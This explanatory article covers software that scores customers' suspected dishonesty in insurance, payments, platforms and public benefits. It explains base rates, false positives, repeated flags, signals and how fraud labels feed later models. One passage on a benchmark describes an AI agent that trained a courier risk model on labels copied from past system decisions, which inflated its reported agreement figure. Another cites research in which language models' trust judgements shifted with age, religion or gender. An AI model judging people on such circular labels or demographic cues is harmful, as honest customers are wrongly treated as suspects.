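# AI systems that infer customers' trustworthiness and treat honest people as suspects

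## What suspicion scoring is and why it catches honest people

Suspicion scoring means using software to estimate how likely a person, claim, payment or account is to be dishonest. Insurers, payment firms, shops, online platforms and benefit agencies use the results to decide whom to pay or serve at once and whom to check, delay, refuse or ban. Some of the software applies rules that people wrote, such as a limit on payments in quick succession. Much of it learns from past cases labelled "fraud" or "not fraud". The software produces a number, the suspicion score, which vendors usually call a risk score or trust score.

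Suppose a driver reverses into a bollard, photographs the dented bumper and sends the pictures to her insurer with a garage's estimate. Software compares her claim with earlier ones and gives it a suspicion score of 71 out of 100, perhaps because the estimate is high and the policy is new. The insurer holds back claims that score above its threshold of 70, so hers gets a flag, which sends it to a check instead of straight to payment. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), such a check may involve more photos from other angles, the original image files, a live video inspection or a visit. If the investigator finds nothing wrong, the insurer pays, but later than it would have. If he concludes that she inflated the damage, the insurer may pay the undisputed part, refuse the whole claim or, in bad cases, report her.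 Whatever a suspected person loses in this way is a sanction. If the driver told the truth, her flag was a false positive.

Insurers seldom publish their scores or thresholds, but Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, publishes both. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, its Radar software scores each payment from 0 to 99, using hundreds of factors and data from across the businesses that use Stripe. By default, a score of 65 means elevated risk and 75 means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though merchants on some plans can send the latter to a person for review. A payer whose payment scores 74 may have behaved much like one whose payment scores 75. Merchants also influence the blocking threshold. According to Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, they choose between maximum protection, a balance and maximum revenue,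 and the software then manages the threshold. The same customer with the same card could therefore be accepted by one shop and blocked by the next.

Four settings account for most of this activity. In insurance, the software scores claims and applications for cover. In payments and returns, it scores purchases and refunds, and the customer may have a card declined or never receive a refund. Platforms score accounts and what people post or sell through them, and may restrict or close the account. Benefit agencies score claimants or changes in their circumstances, and may stop payments while they ask for evidence. The harm varies a good deal, from a minute's delay when a bookshop declines a card to missed rent when an agency stops a benefit. More is known about benefit systems, because courts, journalists and researchers have examined several of them, while hardly any outsider has tested a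 commercial one.

### Why firms screen

Insurers have good reason to screen claims. They pay claims out of premiums, so their other customers ultimately pay for the false ones. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, reported the latest count by the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body. The value of detected fraud rose 14% in 2025, although the number of cases fell. According to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £14,300 on average, including 51,900 motor claims worth £625 million in all.

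The ABI adds that fraud "pushes up costs for everyone", which is true of the fraud that gets through. The £1.34 billion is money that insurers declined to pay, so it measures what screening saved, or what insurers believe it saved. The saving is still substantial. The ABI puts payouts on private cars at £11.9 billion in 2025. Paying the detected motor frauds would have increased that total by as much as 5%.

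Honest customers are often the direct victims of payment fraud. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put fraud across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on fraudulent credit transfers, so they have good reason to welcome it when their bank delays a transfer to a swindler.

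False evidence has also become easy to make. Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, reports a growing number of claims that use AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially in motor insurance, where people invent accident scenes and damage. It gives no separate count of these, but it reports more than 18,400 suspect claims of all kinds in 2025, worth £233 million. Aviva calls this a record, but the total includes the Direct Line brands for the first time, so some of the rise comes from the merger. Australian insurers say their defences have not kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). In a survey by Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers, 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were fuelling a rise in this kind of fraud,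 and only 32% felt very confident of identifying a deepfake. Verisk has an interest in such answers, but few people who have used a current image generator will doubt that this kind of fraud has become easier.

This also affects honest claimants, because a genuine photo of a dented bumper is now weaker evidence than it was. An insurer that responds by asking everyone for more proof, or by lowering its threshold for suspicion, will delay more genuine claims. Debevoise warns insurers against overcorrecting in this way.

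### What a flag is worth

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are dishonest and 98,000 are honest. The base rate, the share of all screened cases that are dishonest, is 2%. The insurer's model flags 80% of the dishonest claims (1,600) and 5% of the honest ones (4,900). That 5% is the false positive rate, the share of honest cases that the system flags.

The investigators now have 6,500 flagged claims, of which 1,600 are dishonest. The system's precision, the share of flagged claims that are dishonest, is 1,600 divided by 6,500, or about 25%, so about three out of four people under suspicion have done nothing wrong.

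The system flags only 5% of honest claimants, yet 75% of the claimants it flags are honest, because honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1. The two figures are easy to confuse, and a vendor can truthfully advertise the 5% to an insurer whose investigators will mostly be investigating honest people.

A flagged claim has a 25% chance of being dishonest, about twelve times the 2% chance for a claim picked at random. That is a decent reason to look more closely at the claim, but a poor reason to refuse payment.

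A 2% base rate is roughly right for British motor insurance. Insurance Post's *UK motor insurance once again hits record claims payouts* gives 2.5 million claims for 2025, and 51,900 detected frauds are 2.1% of that. The two counts do not match perfectly, because the claims are for private cars, while the ABI's breakdown of the previous year's fraud figures also included commercial policies. Nobody knows how much fraud insurers miss, or how many of the detected cases were honest claims.

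Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of dishonest cases that the system catches and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table uses the same model, with *c* at 80% and *f* at 5%, and changes only how common dishonesty is among the 100,000 cases.

| Base rate | Dishonest cases flagged | Honest cases flagged | Precision |
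|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 0.015% | 12 | 4,999 | 0.2% |

The bottom row shows card payments. About 0.015% of card transactions by number were fraudulent between 2022 and 2024, according to the EBA. No payment firm could use the insurer's model, since it would stop one payment in twenty to catch twelve frauds in every 100,000 payments. To reach even 25% precision at that base rate while still catching 80% of the fraud, the model would need a false positive rate of roughly 0.036%, about 140 times lower. A false positive rate that sounds excellent where fraud is common may therefore be useless where it is rare, and a firm that moves a model from the first setting to the second should expect precision to fall sharply.

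The insurer can also change the threshold. If the insurer raises it, the system might catch only half of the dishonest claims but flag just 1% of the honest ones. That gives 1,000 dishonest and 980 honest flags, a precision of about 50%, but 1,000 frauds go unflagged, up from 400. If the insurer lowers it until the system catches 95% of the fraud and flags 20% of the honest claims, the system flags 1,900 dishonest claims and 19,600 honest ones, and precision drops to 9%. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and to whom.

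On a page since marked as deprecated, Stripe gave figures for its fraud tools for businesses that issue their own cards. When set to stop fraud, the tools had a precision of 10–15% and caught 25–30% of all fraud. When set to approve more payments, their precision rose to 25–30%, but they caught only 10–15% of fraud. At every setting, most of the payments they flagged were genuine. Stripe sells the tools and offered the figures only as rough guidance, but they are plausible. They imply that something like 0.02% to 0.03% of the money spent was fraudulent, close to the European card fraud rate of 0.033% by value.

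Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, hides all of this. The insurer's model in the worked example is 94.7% accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The same problem appears in published research. Huo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks in Credit Card Fraud*, set out to reduce needless calls to cardholders and reported an accuracy of 99.88%. Their synthetic dataset contained 24 million payments, of which 30,000 were fraudulent, so flagging nothing would score 99.875%. The model may be good, but its accuracy gives no reason to think so. The false positive rate and precision would have shown whether it is.

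### One person, screened many times

So far each claim has come from a different person and been scored once. An honest driver may make one claim in ten years, but she also pays by card most days, returns a few parcels a year and logs in to a dozen accounts, and software may score her each time.

If a system has a false positive rate of 1% per screening and its errors are independent, an honest person's chance of getting through 50 screenings without a flag is 0.99^50, or about 60%. She therefore has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. At a false positive rate of 5%, that chance is 92%.

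Payment systems flag much more rarely than that. At the middle setting in Stripe's figures, the tools affected 0.02–0.04% of the money cardholders tried to spend. If the share of payments was similar, someone who paid by card once a day would have about a one in ten chance of being flagged over a year. The flag would most likely be a mistake, which for most people is only a nuisance.

The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong. A score depends on features of the person and her circumstances, and many of those change little between screenings. Someone with an irregular income, or an address that she shares with many strangers, will look unusual every time. Consider 1,000 honest people who each go through 50 screenings, with an average false positive rate of 1%. The system will produce about 500 false flags whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, about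 395 people will be flagged, most of them only once. If the errors depend entirely on the person, ten people will be flagged every time and the other 990 never. In an intermediate case, 50 people might face a 20% chance at each screening and get about ten flags each.

The false positive rate is 1% in all three cases, so a firm that reports only this rate leaves out what matters most to the honest people it flags, which is how often each of them is flagged. Clustering is good in that fewer honest people ever come under suspicion, but being flagged ten or fifty times is worse than being flagged once. An investigator may also take each new flag as confirmation of the last, when it is really the same mistake repeated.

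Changing to another company may not help either. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this by counting systemic failures, in which every system a person deals with fails them, and dividing their observed rate by the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. Suppose three insurers each wrongly flag 5% of honest customers. If their errors were independent, all three would flag one honest customer in 8,000. If the real figure were one in 100, the ratio would be 80.

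*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), a follow-up study of deployed systems, found shared failures of this kind in several settings, and improving the models mostly did not remove them. In a dermatology test, the models tended to fail together on images that two human specialists had also got wrong. Where both specialists had been right, the models failed together about as often as chance would predict. This suggests that hard cases are one cause. Shared training data or components may be another. None of this evidence concerns fraud, and nobody has published the ratio for insurers or payment firms. But the conditions for shared failures seem to be present there too, since an honest person with unusual circumstances is a hard case, and a network such as Stripe's draws on data from many merchants at once.

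### Fraud, mistake and untrustworthiness

The arithmetic above assumes that a case is either honest or dishonest and that somebody can tell which. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, has had to define the difference. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) sorts overpayments into three kinds. An overpayment is fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or did not report a change, if they could reasonably be expected to understand the effect, and if there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Claimant error is the same failure without any sign of fraudulent intent. Official error is the government's own mistake. In the year to March 2026, fraud came to 2.2% of benefit spending, claimant error to 0.6% and official error to 0.4%.

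Fraud is the largest part of these figures, but the difference between the first two kinds depends on what the claimant intended. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that suspicion of intent is enough for a case to count as fraud and that the estimates "are not a measure of proven fraud". The headline figure also leaves out some honest overpayments. In Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illness or disability, the DWP excluded overpayments worth 3.6% of spending because it would not expect the claimants to know that they had to report the change. The headline overpayment rate for that benefit, including fraud, was 2.3%.

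How accurate a system looks therefore depends on what it counts as a hit. In Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, 21 claims in 100 were overpaid, whether through fraud or error. At that base rate, the model from the worked example would reach a precision of 81%, but only at finding overpaid claims. An unknown share of those would belong to people who had made a mistake, or whose caseworker had. The DWP can at least estimate the shares of fraud and error because its staff review randomly chosen claims, 13,043 in the latest round, while British insurers publish figures only for the cases they detect.

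Insurers face the same difficulty with less information. The most common type of fraud in the ABI's 2025 figures was exaggerated loss, with 26,900 cases, and there is no sharp border between lying about the value of a carpet and making a hopeful guess. *The changing face of insurance fraudsters* (Worsfold, 2026) describes the industry's growing trouble in telling deliberate deception from opportunism and financial hardship. Debevoise reminds insurers that to refuse a claim in full, they may have to show intentional deception rather than mistake, ambiguity or "aggressive estimating". Aviva uses "suspect claims" and "fraud detected" for the same 18,400 cases.

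Calling someone untrustworthy is a broader accusation than saying they committed fraud or made a mistake, because it predicts how they will behave in general. A score for a single act can come to be treated as a judgement of the person without anyone deciding that it should. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, when a merchant refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe's Radar system adds the email address and card to the merchant's block list, so a judgement about one purchase becomes a rule about a customer. A merchant who knows that a blocked payment was genuine can put the customer on an allow list. Radar then stops blocking that card or email address, but it does not retry the payment.

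## The signals from which trust is inferred

Many suspicion scores mix judgements of an act with judgements of a person because they combine two kinds of input. Some inputs are evidence of an act, and would probably look different if the person had been honest. Others show only that the person shares some circumstance with people who cheated before, which would be true whether or not she cheated.

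If the metadata in a driver's photo of her dented bumper give a date before her policy began, that is evidence about her claim, since few honest claimants would have such a photo. Living in a district with many false claims only makes her resemble people who have made them, because her address would be the same whether or not her own claim was honest.

Suppose each of the two signals is ten times as common among dishonest claims as among honest ones. If 2% of all claims are dishonest, either signal raises the chance that hers is dishonest to about 17%. She can explain the photo, perhaps by showing that her camera's clock was wrong, but nothing she sends will change her district's record, which will count against her next claim too. Judging customers by their resemblance to others is therefore a likely source of the repeated false flags described above. Philosophers disagree about whether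 it also wrongs those customers.

### Conduct in the case and before it

A customer's conduct in the case itself is usually the best evidence. Sift, an American company that scores activity on thousands of websites and apps, gives an example in a guide for the people it screens (Sift, 2025). An account is four hours old, and its user has changed her card details twice and bought three things in the last hour. Someone working through a list of stolen card numbers would leave that trail, but so might a new customer whose bank declined her first card. The shop can at least ask her about things she actually did.

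Not everything a customer does is evidence of fraud. Sift gives the hypothetical example of a shoe shop where buying size 15 at a certain time of day is associated with fraud. The pattern might be real, perhaps because thieves resell large sizes, but it counts against every honest customer who buys that size at that hour.

Past conduct is evidence about a customer, though not about the present act. According to Stripe's *Fraud scores explained*, established customers with successful payments generally get lower fraud scores than new or inactive ones. This is sensible, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage before they have done anything.

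Shops that score customers on their returns are counting behaviour that the shops allow. The Retail Equation helps chains such as Best Buy and Sephora decide whether to accept a return, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *I got access to my secret consumer score. Now you can, too*, a reprint of a 2019 New York Times article. Techlicious reports that Best Buy used the company's analysis to bar some people from returning anything. The company sends people a report on their returns if they ask for one. A count of returns would rank an honest shopper who orders three sizes of a dress and returns two as a worse customer than one who cheats by wearing a dress once and sending it back. In June 2019 the Consumer Education Foundation, a Californian consumer group, petitioned the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against scores of this kind in *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019).

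### Devices and places

Device signals are strong evidence when the suspected act is impersonation. If a thief logs in to a stolen account, the owner has done nothing wrong, and her good record doesn't help in judging the login. An unknown browser and several failed passwords are much more useful. Sift uses this example to explain why it scores interactions rather than people. Each login, post or purchase gets its own score from 0 to 100 for one type of fraud on one website.

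Sift carries some of a person's history from one business to another, although it does not give each person a single score that applies everywhere. Its inputs include how often businesses in its network have labelled an internet address fraudulent and how many other users log in from that address. It can also tell a business how often others have blocked an email address. Sift's chief executive told the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill that if someone used a device for a stolen-card order on Yelp, Sift could flag that device on Airbnb. An honest person who buys such a device second-hand, or shares a hostel's internet connection, could come under suspicion because of what someone else did.

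Hill asked Sift for her file in 2019 and received more than 400 pages. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, it contained every message she had sent to Airbnb hosts, years of takeaway orders and a log of each time she had opened a cryptocurrency app. Many entries had percentages for "fraud" or "abuse". The file is much stronger evidence of what Sift collected than an advertisement would be, but it does not show how much any item affected a score. Sift now advertises more than 16,000 signals and gives businesses the top 20 reasons for a score, so a reviewer can in principle see whether the reasons concern what the customer did or whom the customer resembles.

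Some of the signals are crude. An illustration in Sift's guide marks an address at gmx.com as nine times riskier and one at yopmail.com as eight times riskier, but gives no baseline for either. Yopmail offers throwaway addresses, which are useful for fraud. GMX is an ordinary email provider with millions of users in Germany. Even if the ninefold figure is right, a GMX address alone justifies little suspicion. At the European card fraud rate of 0.015%, it would raise the chance of fraud to about 0.14%, so more than 99.8% of payers with such an address would be honest.

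Airbnb's screening for parties relies heavily on location. It blocks some bookings of entire homes or steers the guest towards a private room or hotel. Airbnb's *Building trust* lists the guest's time on the platform, positive reviews, distance from the listing and length of trip as signals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds last-minute booking. Tech.co's *Airbnb Crashes Party on Raucous Rentals with AI Crackdown* reports that the guest's age and how close the booking is to a birthday also count. It quotes the manager in charge, who considers a one-night booking on New Year's Eve by someone from the same city likely to be a party.

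That guess is fair and rests partly on conduct, since the guest chose the date and the house, but it is wrong for a couple who want a night away from their children. Airbnb's *Cracking down on parties this Halloween weekend* says the system deterred more than 23,500 people in the United States from booking entire homes over Halloween 2025. Airbnb does not say how many of them had planned a party, but it does say that about 0.06% of American reservations in 2025 led to a report of one. The true rate among attempted bookings must be higher, because the screening stops some parties and neighbours do not report them all. Suppose it was ten times as high at Halloween, at 0.6%. If the insurer's model from the worked example were used, about one in eleven of the bookings it flagged would be for a party. Airbnb's model may be much more accurate, but it would have to be if most of the 23,500 were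 planning parties.

### Wording and manner

Some systems score how a person fills in a form. Stripe's *Identity risk scoring* lists typing rhythm, mouse movement, time spent on each field and whether the user pastes or types their email address. These signals separate people from scripts fairly directly, because a script that fills in a thousand forms types differently from a person. They are weaker evidence of a person's honesty, because someone who uses a password manager or dictation software will also produce an odd rhythm.

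One insurer appeared to make the much bolder claim that its software could detect dishonesty from a face or voice. Lemonade, an American company whose customers report losses in videos recorded on their phones, wrote on Twitter in May 2021 that its AI analysed the videos for signs of fraud and picked up non-verbal cues that traditional insurers missed. After an outcry, it deleted the posts and said that it had meant facial recognition, which it used to find people claiming under several identities, and that it did not let software refuse claims. Matching one face to two names is good evidence of fraud, but a nervous manner is at best something a claimant has in common with fraudsters, since honest people who have just been burgled are nervous too. Outsiders have only Lemonade's promotional posts and its later explanation to go on.

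The evidence is better for Rotterdam's welfare department, because Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the city's model and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 inputs to rank people on benefits for investigation, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, the length of their last relationship, whether they played sport and how often they had emailed the city. Dozens of inputs were caseworkers' impressions, such as how well a claimant could convince and influence others. An impression might come from an interview years earlier, or from an official who disliked the claimant, but the model treated it like any other data. The city stopped using the model in 2021. This was a public system and does not show that insurers feed their staff's impressions into scores, but an insurer that scores its call handlers' notes would face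 the same problem.

### A patent for scoring character

Trooly, an American start-up that Airbnb bought in 2017, set out to score people's trustworthiness in general. Its patent, *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person* (Baveja, Sarma and Dalvi, 2015), describes software that searches for documents about a person, such as web pages, social media posts and comments, and estimates how likely each one is to concern the right person. The software checks each document for words, images or links listed in a dictionary for a given trait, then adds up the weighted matches. The traits include neuroticism, narcissism and "badness", along with behaviour such as involvement in drugs, sex work or civil litigation, and writing "online content with negative language". A scoring system combines the trait figures into a single trustworthiness score.

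Very few of these signals are evidence that a guest will damage a flat. Suing a landlord is lawful, and an angry post may be about a football team. If the first step matched documents to the wrong person, the system would judge a guest on someone else's records.

In February 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, filed a complaint with the FTC, *In re Airbnb*, alleging that Airbnb secretly rates customers with the patented algorithm and so breaks the laws on unfair and deceptive practices and on consumer reports. But most of the complaint's information about the algorithm's inputs comes from the patent, which describes what the inventor wanted to protect and not necessarily what Airbnb runs. Boing Boing's *Airbnb has software that searches social media to identify creeps and psychopaths* (2020) reports that an Airbnb spokesperson told Business Insider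 the company did not use all of the patent's screening features. Travel Weekly's *Airbnb can now scan guests on social media for psychopathic tendencies* quotes a similar denial, that a patent filing "does not mean we necessarily implement all or part" of it. Neither statement rules out that Airbnb used some of the features. EPIC's *Supplemental information concerning In re Airbnb complaint* (2022) concedes that little is known about how Airbnb uses Trooly's system.

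Airbnb does confirm that it scores every reservation for risk, using hundreds of signals. *Is Airbnb using an algorithm to ban users from the platform?* (2022), an inquiry by the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, also reports a suggestive case. A Melbourne masseur with only good reviews lost his account after what Airbnb called a standard security review, which had linked the account to online advertisements for adult services. So Airbnb used information from outside its platform, of a sort that the patent lists, to exclude a customer whose conduct as a guest had drawn no complaint. It is unclear from the email whether Trooly's software, another tool or an employee found the advertisements. CHOICE reads Airbnb's repeated updates to the patent as a sign that the algorithm is in use, but this is weak evidence, since companies maintain patents for many reasons.

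### Social ties

The patent also covers scoring by association. If one person indicates that she trusts another, the software can use her score to adjust the other's. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that applies the same idea to find organised abuse of discounts at Meituan, a Chinese retail platform with more than 470 million users. In one common scheme, an organiser recruits friends, relatives or strangers to buy subsidised cooking oil or beer up to the limit per account, and then resells it. In another, a shopkeeper who earns cashback on sales gets people to place needless orders.

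The system links two shoppers if they bought the same product on the same day and also share something else, such as the shop, the neighbourhood, a coupon type or a group chat in the app. It gives each link a weight. Let *a* be the number of times that the two appear together and *m* the larger of their separate totals. With the default setting,

weight = (*a* / *m*) × 1 / (1 + e^−*m*).

The last factor is meant to lower the weight when there is little evidence, but it lowers it only slightly. Two accomplices who each order ten times, with seven of their orders coinciding, get a weight of 0.70, while two strangers who each order once, on the same day, get 0.73.

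A link's weight only partly determines its influence, because a neural network also learns how much attention to give each link. The network starts with identical data on every shopper, so everything it learns about a person comes from her links. It marks the 1.2% of shoppers whose patterns look most anomalous as "seeds", then adds anyone tied closely enough to a seed.

In a test on data from 5.7 million shoppers, the team estimated that 91% of those the system flagged were fraudsters, against 47% for the most accurate older fraud detector built to find dense groups. The system also flagged about 8,400 honest people. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the ten largest groups of shoppers. The honest ones had used the same shop as fraudsters, often in the same period. Of these honest shoppers, 92% had bought the popular products that the fraudsters wanted, and 79% had made fewer than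 five purchases. They were flagged for resembling fraudsters, and each would have escaped the flag by shopping elsewhere or the following week.

Meituan did not punish the people its system wrongly flagged, because it applies separate rules based on how much and how often a flagged person buys. Only 479 of these false positives reached even medium risk under those rules. The platform sensibly examined people because of their associations but blocked them only for their conduct. But this makes the results from live use harder to interpret. During a week in November 2024 the system reached a precision of 93%, but Li and colleagues counted anyone the rules graded as risky as a fraudster, so the figure measures agreement between the system and the rules. No one checked those people independently.

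A flag may be harsh even when it is correct. In the abuse cases that Meituan's staff reported, 82% of the people involved also made ordinary purchases, and some participants do not know the rules. A woman who orders beer as a favour to her cousin may count as a fraudster. The system blocked about 72,700 transactions a day and saved $27,945, or 38 cents per transaction, so the money at stake in each case is small.

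### Demographic circumstances

The clearest view of scoring by circumstance comes from a public system that used no machine learning at all. DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, paid a grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a profile to help choose whose address to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print the formula and its tables:

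suspicion score = R1 × (R2 + R3).

R1 depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lower two levels of vocational training (MBO 1–2), 1.1 for the upper two (MBO 3–4), 1.0 for higher professional education (HBO) and 0.8 for university. R2 depends on students' age and how far they live from their parents. It ranges from 120 for students aged 15 to 18 who share their parents' postcode but not their house number to 5 for those aged 25 or over who live more than 50 kilometres away. R3 adds at most 30 points for certain students over 20, depending on how their ages in DUO's and the municipality's records compare and how long they have lived away from home.

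A 19-year-old in MBO 3–4 who rents a room 1.5 kilometres from her parents has an R1 of 1.1, an R2 of 85 and an R3 of zero. Her score is 1.1 × 85 = 93.5, which the published table rounds to 94. DUO classed scores of 80 or more as very high risk and scores of 60 to 79 as high risk. If she went to university and kept the same room, she would score 0.8 × 85 = 68. If she also lived 30 kilometres from her parents instead, her R2 would fall to 25 and her score to 20, which is low risk. The table gives the scores for students aged 19 or 20, with those in the two high-risk bands in bold.

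| Distance from parents | R2 | MBO 1–2 | MBO 3–4 | HBO | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 km | 85 | **102** | **94** | **85** | **68** |
| 5–10 km | 65 | **78** | **72** | **65** | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 40 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 20–50 km | 25 | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

None of these inputs shows whether a student sleeps at her registered address. Distance from her parents' home comes closest, because a student who still lives with them may find it easiest to borrow an address nearby. But many honest students rent near their parents, especially if they have a job or a sick relative there. Type of education has no obvious connection with registering a false address, yet it raises a vocational student's score 37.5% above that of a university student in the same house.

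In a first audit in 2023, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit combined DUO's data with statistics on students' countries of birth and origin and found that the profile disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. DUO had never used origin as an input, but the formula selected for it indirectly because vocational students and students living near their parents were more likely to have such a background. In 2024 the responsible minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced €61 million in compensation.

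Holstege and colleagues then tested whether an auditor without data on origin could have found the problem. Their software repeatedly split the 2014 students into groups with similar education, age and distance, looking for groups that the profile had treated differently, and ended with three.

| Group | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
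| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

By these figures, the third group made up 16% of the students and about 41% of those classed as high risk. The 2019 data were similar. In one group 46% were classed as high risk and in the other 17%, and the estimated shares with a non-European background were 36% and 14%.

The software grouped students by the same three characteristics that the formula uses, so the groups' scores were bound to differ. The important finding is the link with origin, which the auditors could find only with the outside statistics. The shares are estimates because the auditors had no data on individual students' origins.

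The audit also does not show whether students in the third group misused the grant more often, which some people would consider a reason to check them more. DUO had recorded outcomes for only 3,179 students whose cases its staff had examined, so Holstege and colleagues measured who came under suspicion but not how often the suspicion was right. Even so, an agency that checks one group far more often needs evidence that the group misuses the grant more, and Holstege and colleagues describe DUO's formula as lacking justification.

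Commercial systems use many more inputs, so no single one is likely to weigh as much as education did at DUO. But some inputs are the same. Airbnb also counts it against guests if they live near the listing, and reportedly if they are young. In its 2022 letter, EPIC objected that blocking people by distance could keep residents of mostly minority areas from renting homes in certain places, but it offered no data. Airbnb's formula is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate a guest's score as they can a Dutch student's.

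### Language models as judges

A company can now get a suspicion score without a formula or a set of past cases by giving a language model a description of a customer and asking how far to trust her. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover (2025) studied how language models judge people's trustworthiness from such descriptions. They ran 43,200 simulated experiments with five models in five scenarios, varying how competent, well-meaning and honest the described person was, along with details such as age, religion and gender.

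In most cases the models' trust followed the described qualities, much as human trust does. In some cases it also shifted with age, religion or gender, especially when money was involved. The people were fictional and the models were those available by early 2025, so the study does not show how often a current model would misjudge a real claimant. Still, its findings on decisions about money give insurers and lenders reason for caution about using such models.

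It is also hard to apply the experiment to a claims department, because Lerman and Dover told the models how honest each person was. An insurer's model would have to infer honesty from a claim form, some photographs and perhaps a few emails. If the file also contains a name, a date of birth and an address, the claimant's resemblance to other people can affect the judgement even if nobody chose it as an input. DUO's officials, by contrast, had to write down that a vocational student counted for 1.1 and a university student for 0.8.

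## How mistakes become fraud labels, and how the labels feed the next model

DUO's officials chose the weights in their formula. A model that learns from past cases instead gets its weights from the labels on those cases, so it learns to predict whatever the labels record. Most labels record what somebody did about a suspicion rather than whether the person was dishonest, and an honest person can get a fraud label in several ways.

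### Where labels come from

A conviction is the safest label, because a court has considered intent and heard the defendant. But courts are slow and decide few cases. Investigations are slow too. According to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), reliable labels arrive weeks or months late, and investigators can cover only some of the cases. Firms and agencies therefore also use quicker substitutes.

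An insurer can label every claim it refused on suspicion as fraud. A claimant who lost her receipts, or gave up arguing over £400, then has the same label in the training data as a forger. Withdrawn claims look even more suspicious. A claimant who drops her claim when an investigator asks for bank statements may have been lying, but she may also have found the questions humiliating or decided that a small payout was not worth the trouble.

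Payment firms often use chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a payment because the cardholder disputes it, as fraud labels. A cardholder may dispute her own purchase because she doesn't recognise the shop's trading name on her statement, or because her son bought a game with her card. The next model learns to associate her device and address with fraud. A blocked payment can't produce a chargeback, so the firm usually doesn't find out if it blocked an honest customer.

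An investigator who sees a suspicion score of 90 before opening a file may need less evidence to conclude that the claimant lied. The next model is then trained on that verdict as if it were independent confirmation of the old model's score.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data work in a simulated company, includes a case where an old system's decisions became labels. The agent had to review 308 couriers whom the company's risk engine had warned but not deactivated, and deactivate those who stole orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labeled an earlier courier a thief if the engine had deactivated him or the fraud desk had confirmed a theft. The agent's risk model ranked a courier with the "thief" label as riskier than one without it 93% of the time. But the history was reliable "in one direction only", so the 93% mostly measures agreement with past decisions. The agent was not solely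 at fault, because it used labels recommended in the task's instructions and called them proxies in its own note.

### Sweden's two-day rule

The best-documented case of fraud labels assigned by rule comes from Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. In 2021 it made 4.6 million decisions on this benefit, about three quarters of them automatically, and paid out SEK 10 billion.

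Until the end of 2012, parents had to send in a certificate of absence signed by the child's preschool or school. After the government abolished the certificate, the agency developed what it called a risk profile. Arnek and Lovén, two of the agency's own analysts, write in *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018) that its purpose was to select people whose applications were likely to contain errors. Any error therefore counted as a hit, whatever the reason for it. Staff looked for errors by asking the employer whether the parent had been off work and the preschool whether the child had been away.

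What counted as an error also changed. Staff recorded errors in 10% of randomly chosen applications in 2014. The share rose to 35% in 2015, probably mainly because staff had begun to note every error, however small. Of 269 wrong applications that the agency examined from its 2017 random checks, 40 were wrong by minutes.

From late 2016, an error could also lead to a fraud investigation without anyone first considering whether the parent might have made it on purpose. Until then, a caseworker had judged this. After the change, the agency automatically sent an erroneous application to its investigators if the profile rated it high-risk and the parent had already used the benefit to a certain extent. Arnek and Lovén explain that this helped the agency control how many cases the investigators received.

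The agency has since tried two ways of estimating how many errors were deliberate. For Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019), staff reviewed the incorrect applications from 2017. By then there were 257, because employers and preschools had sent in evidence that changed some of the decisions. Staff classed 154 of them, about 60%, as suspected intentional errors. One of their criteria was whether the parent replied after the agency told her about an error. They counted the error as suspect if she did not reply, but not if she did. A parent who accepted the correction and saw no reason to write back would therefore have received the same label as one who had cheated.

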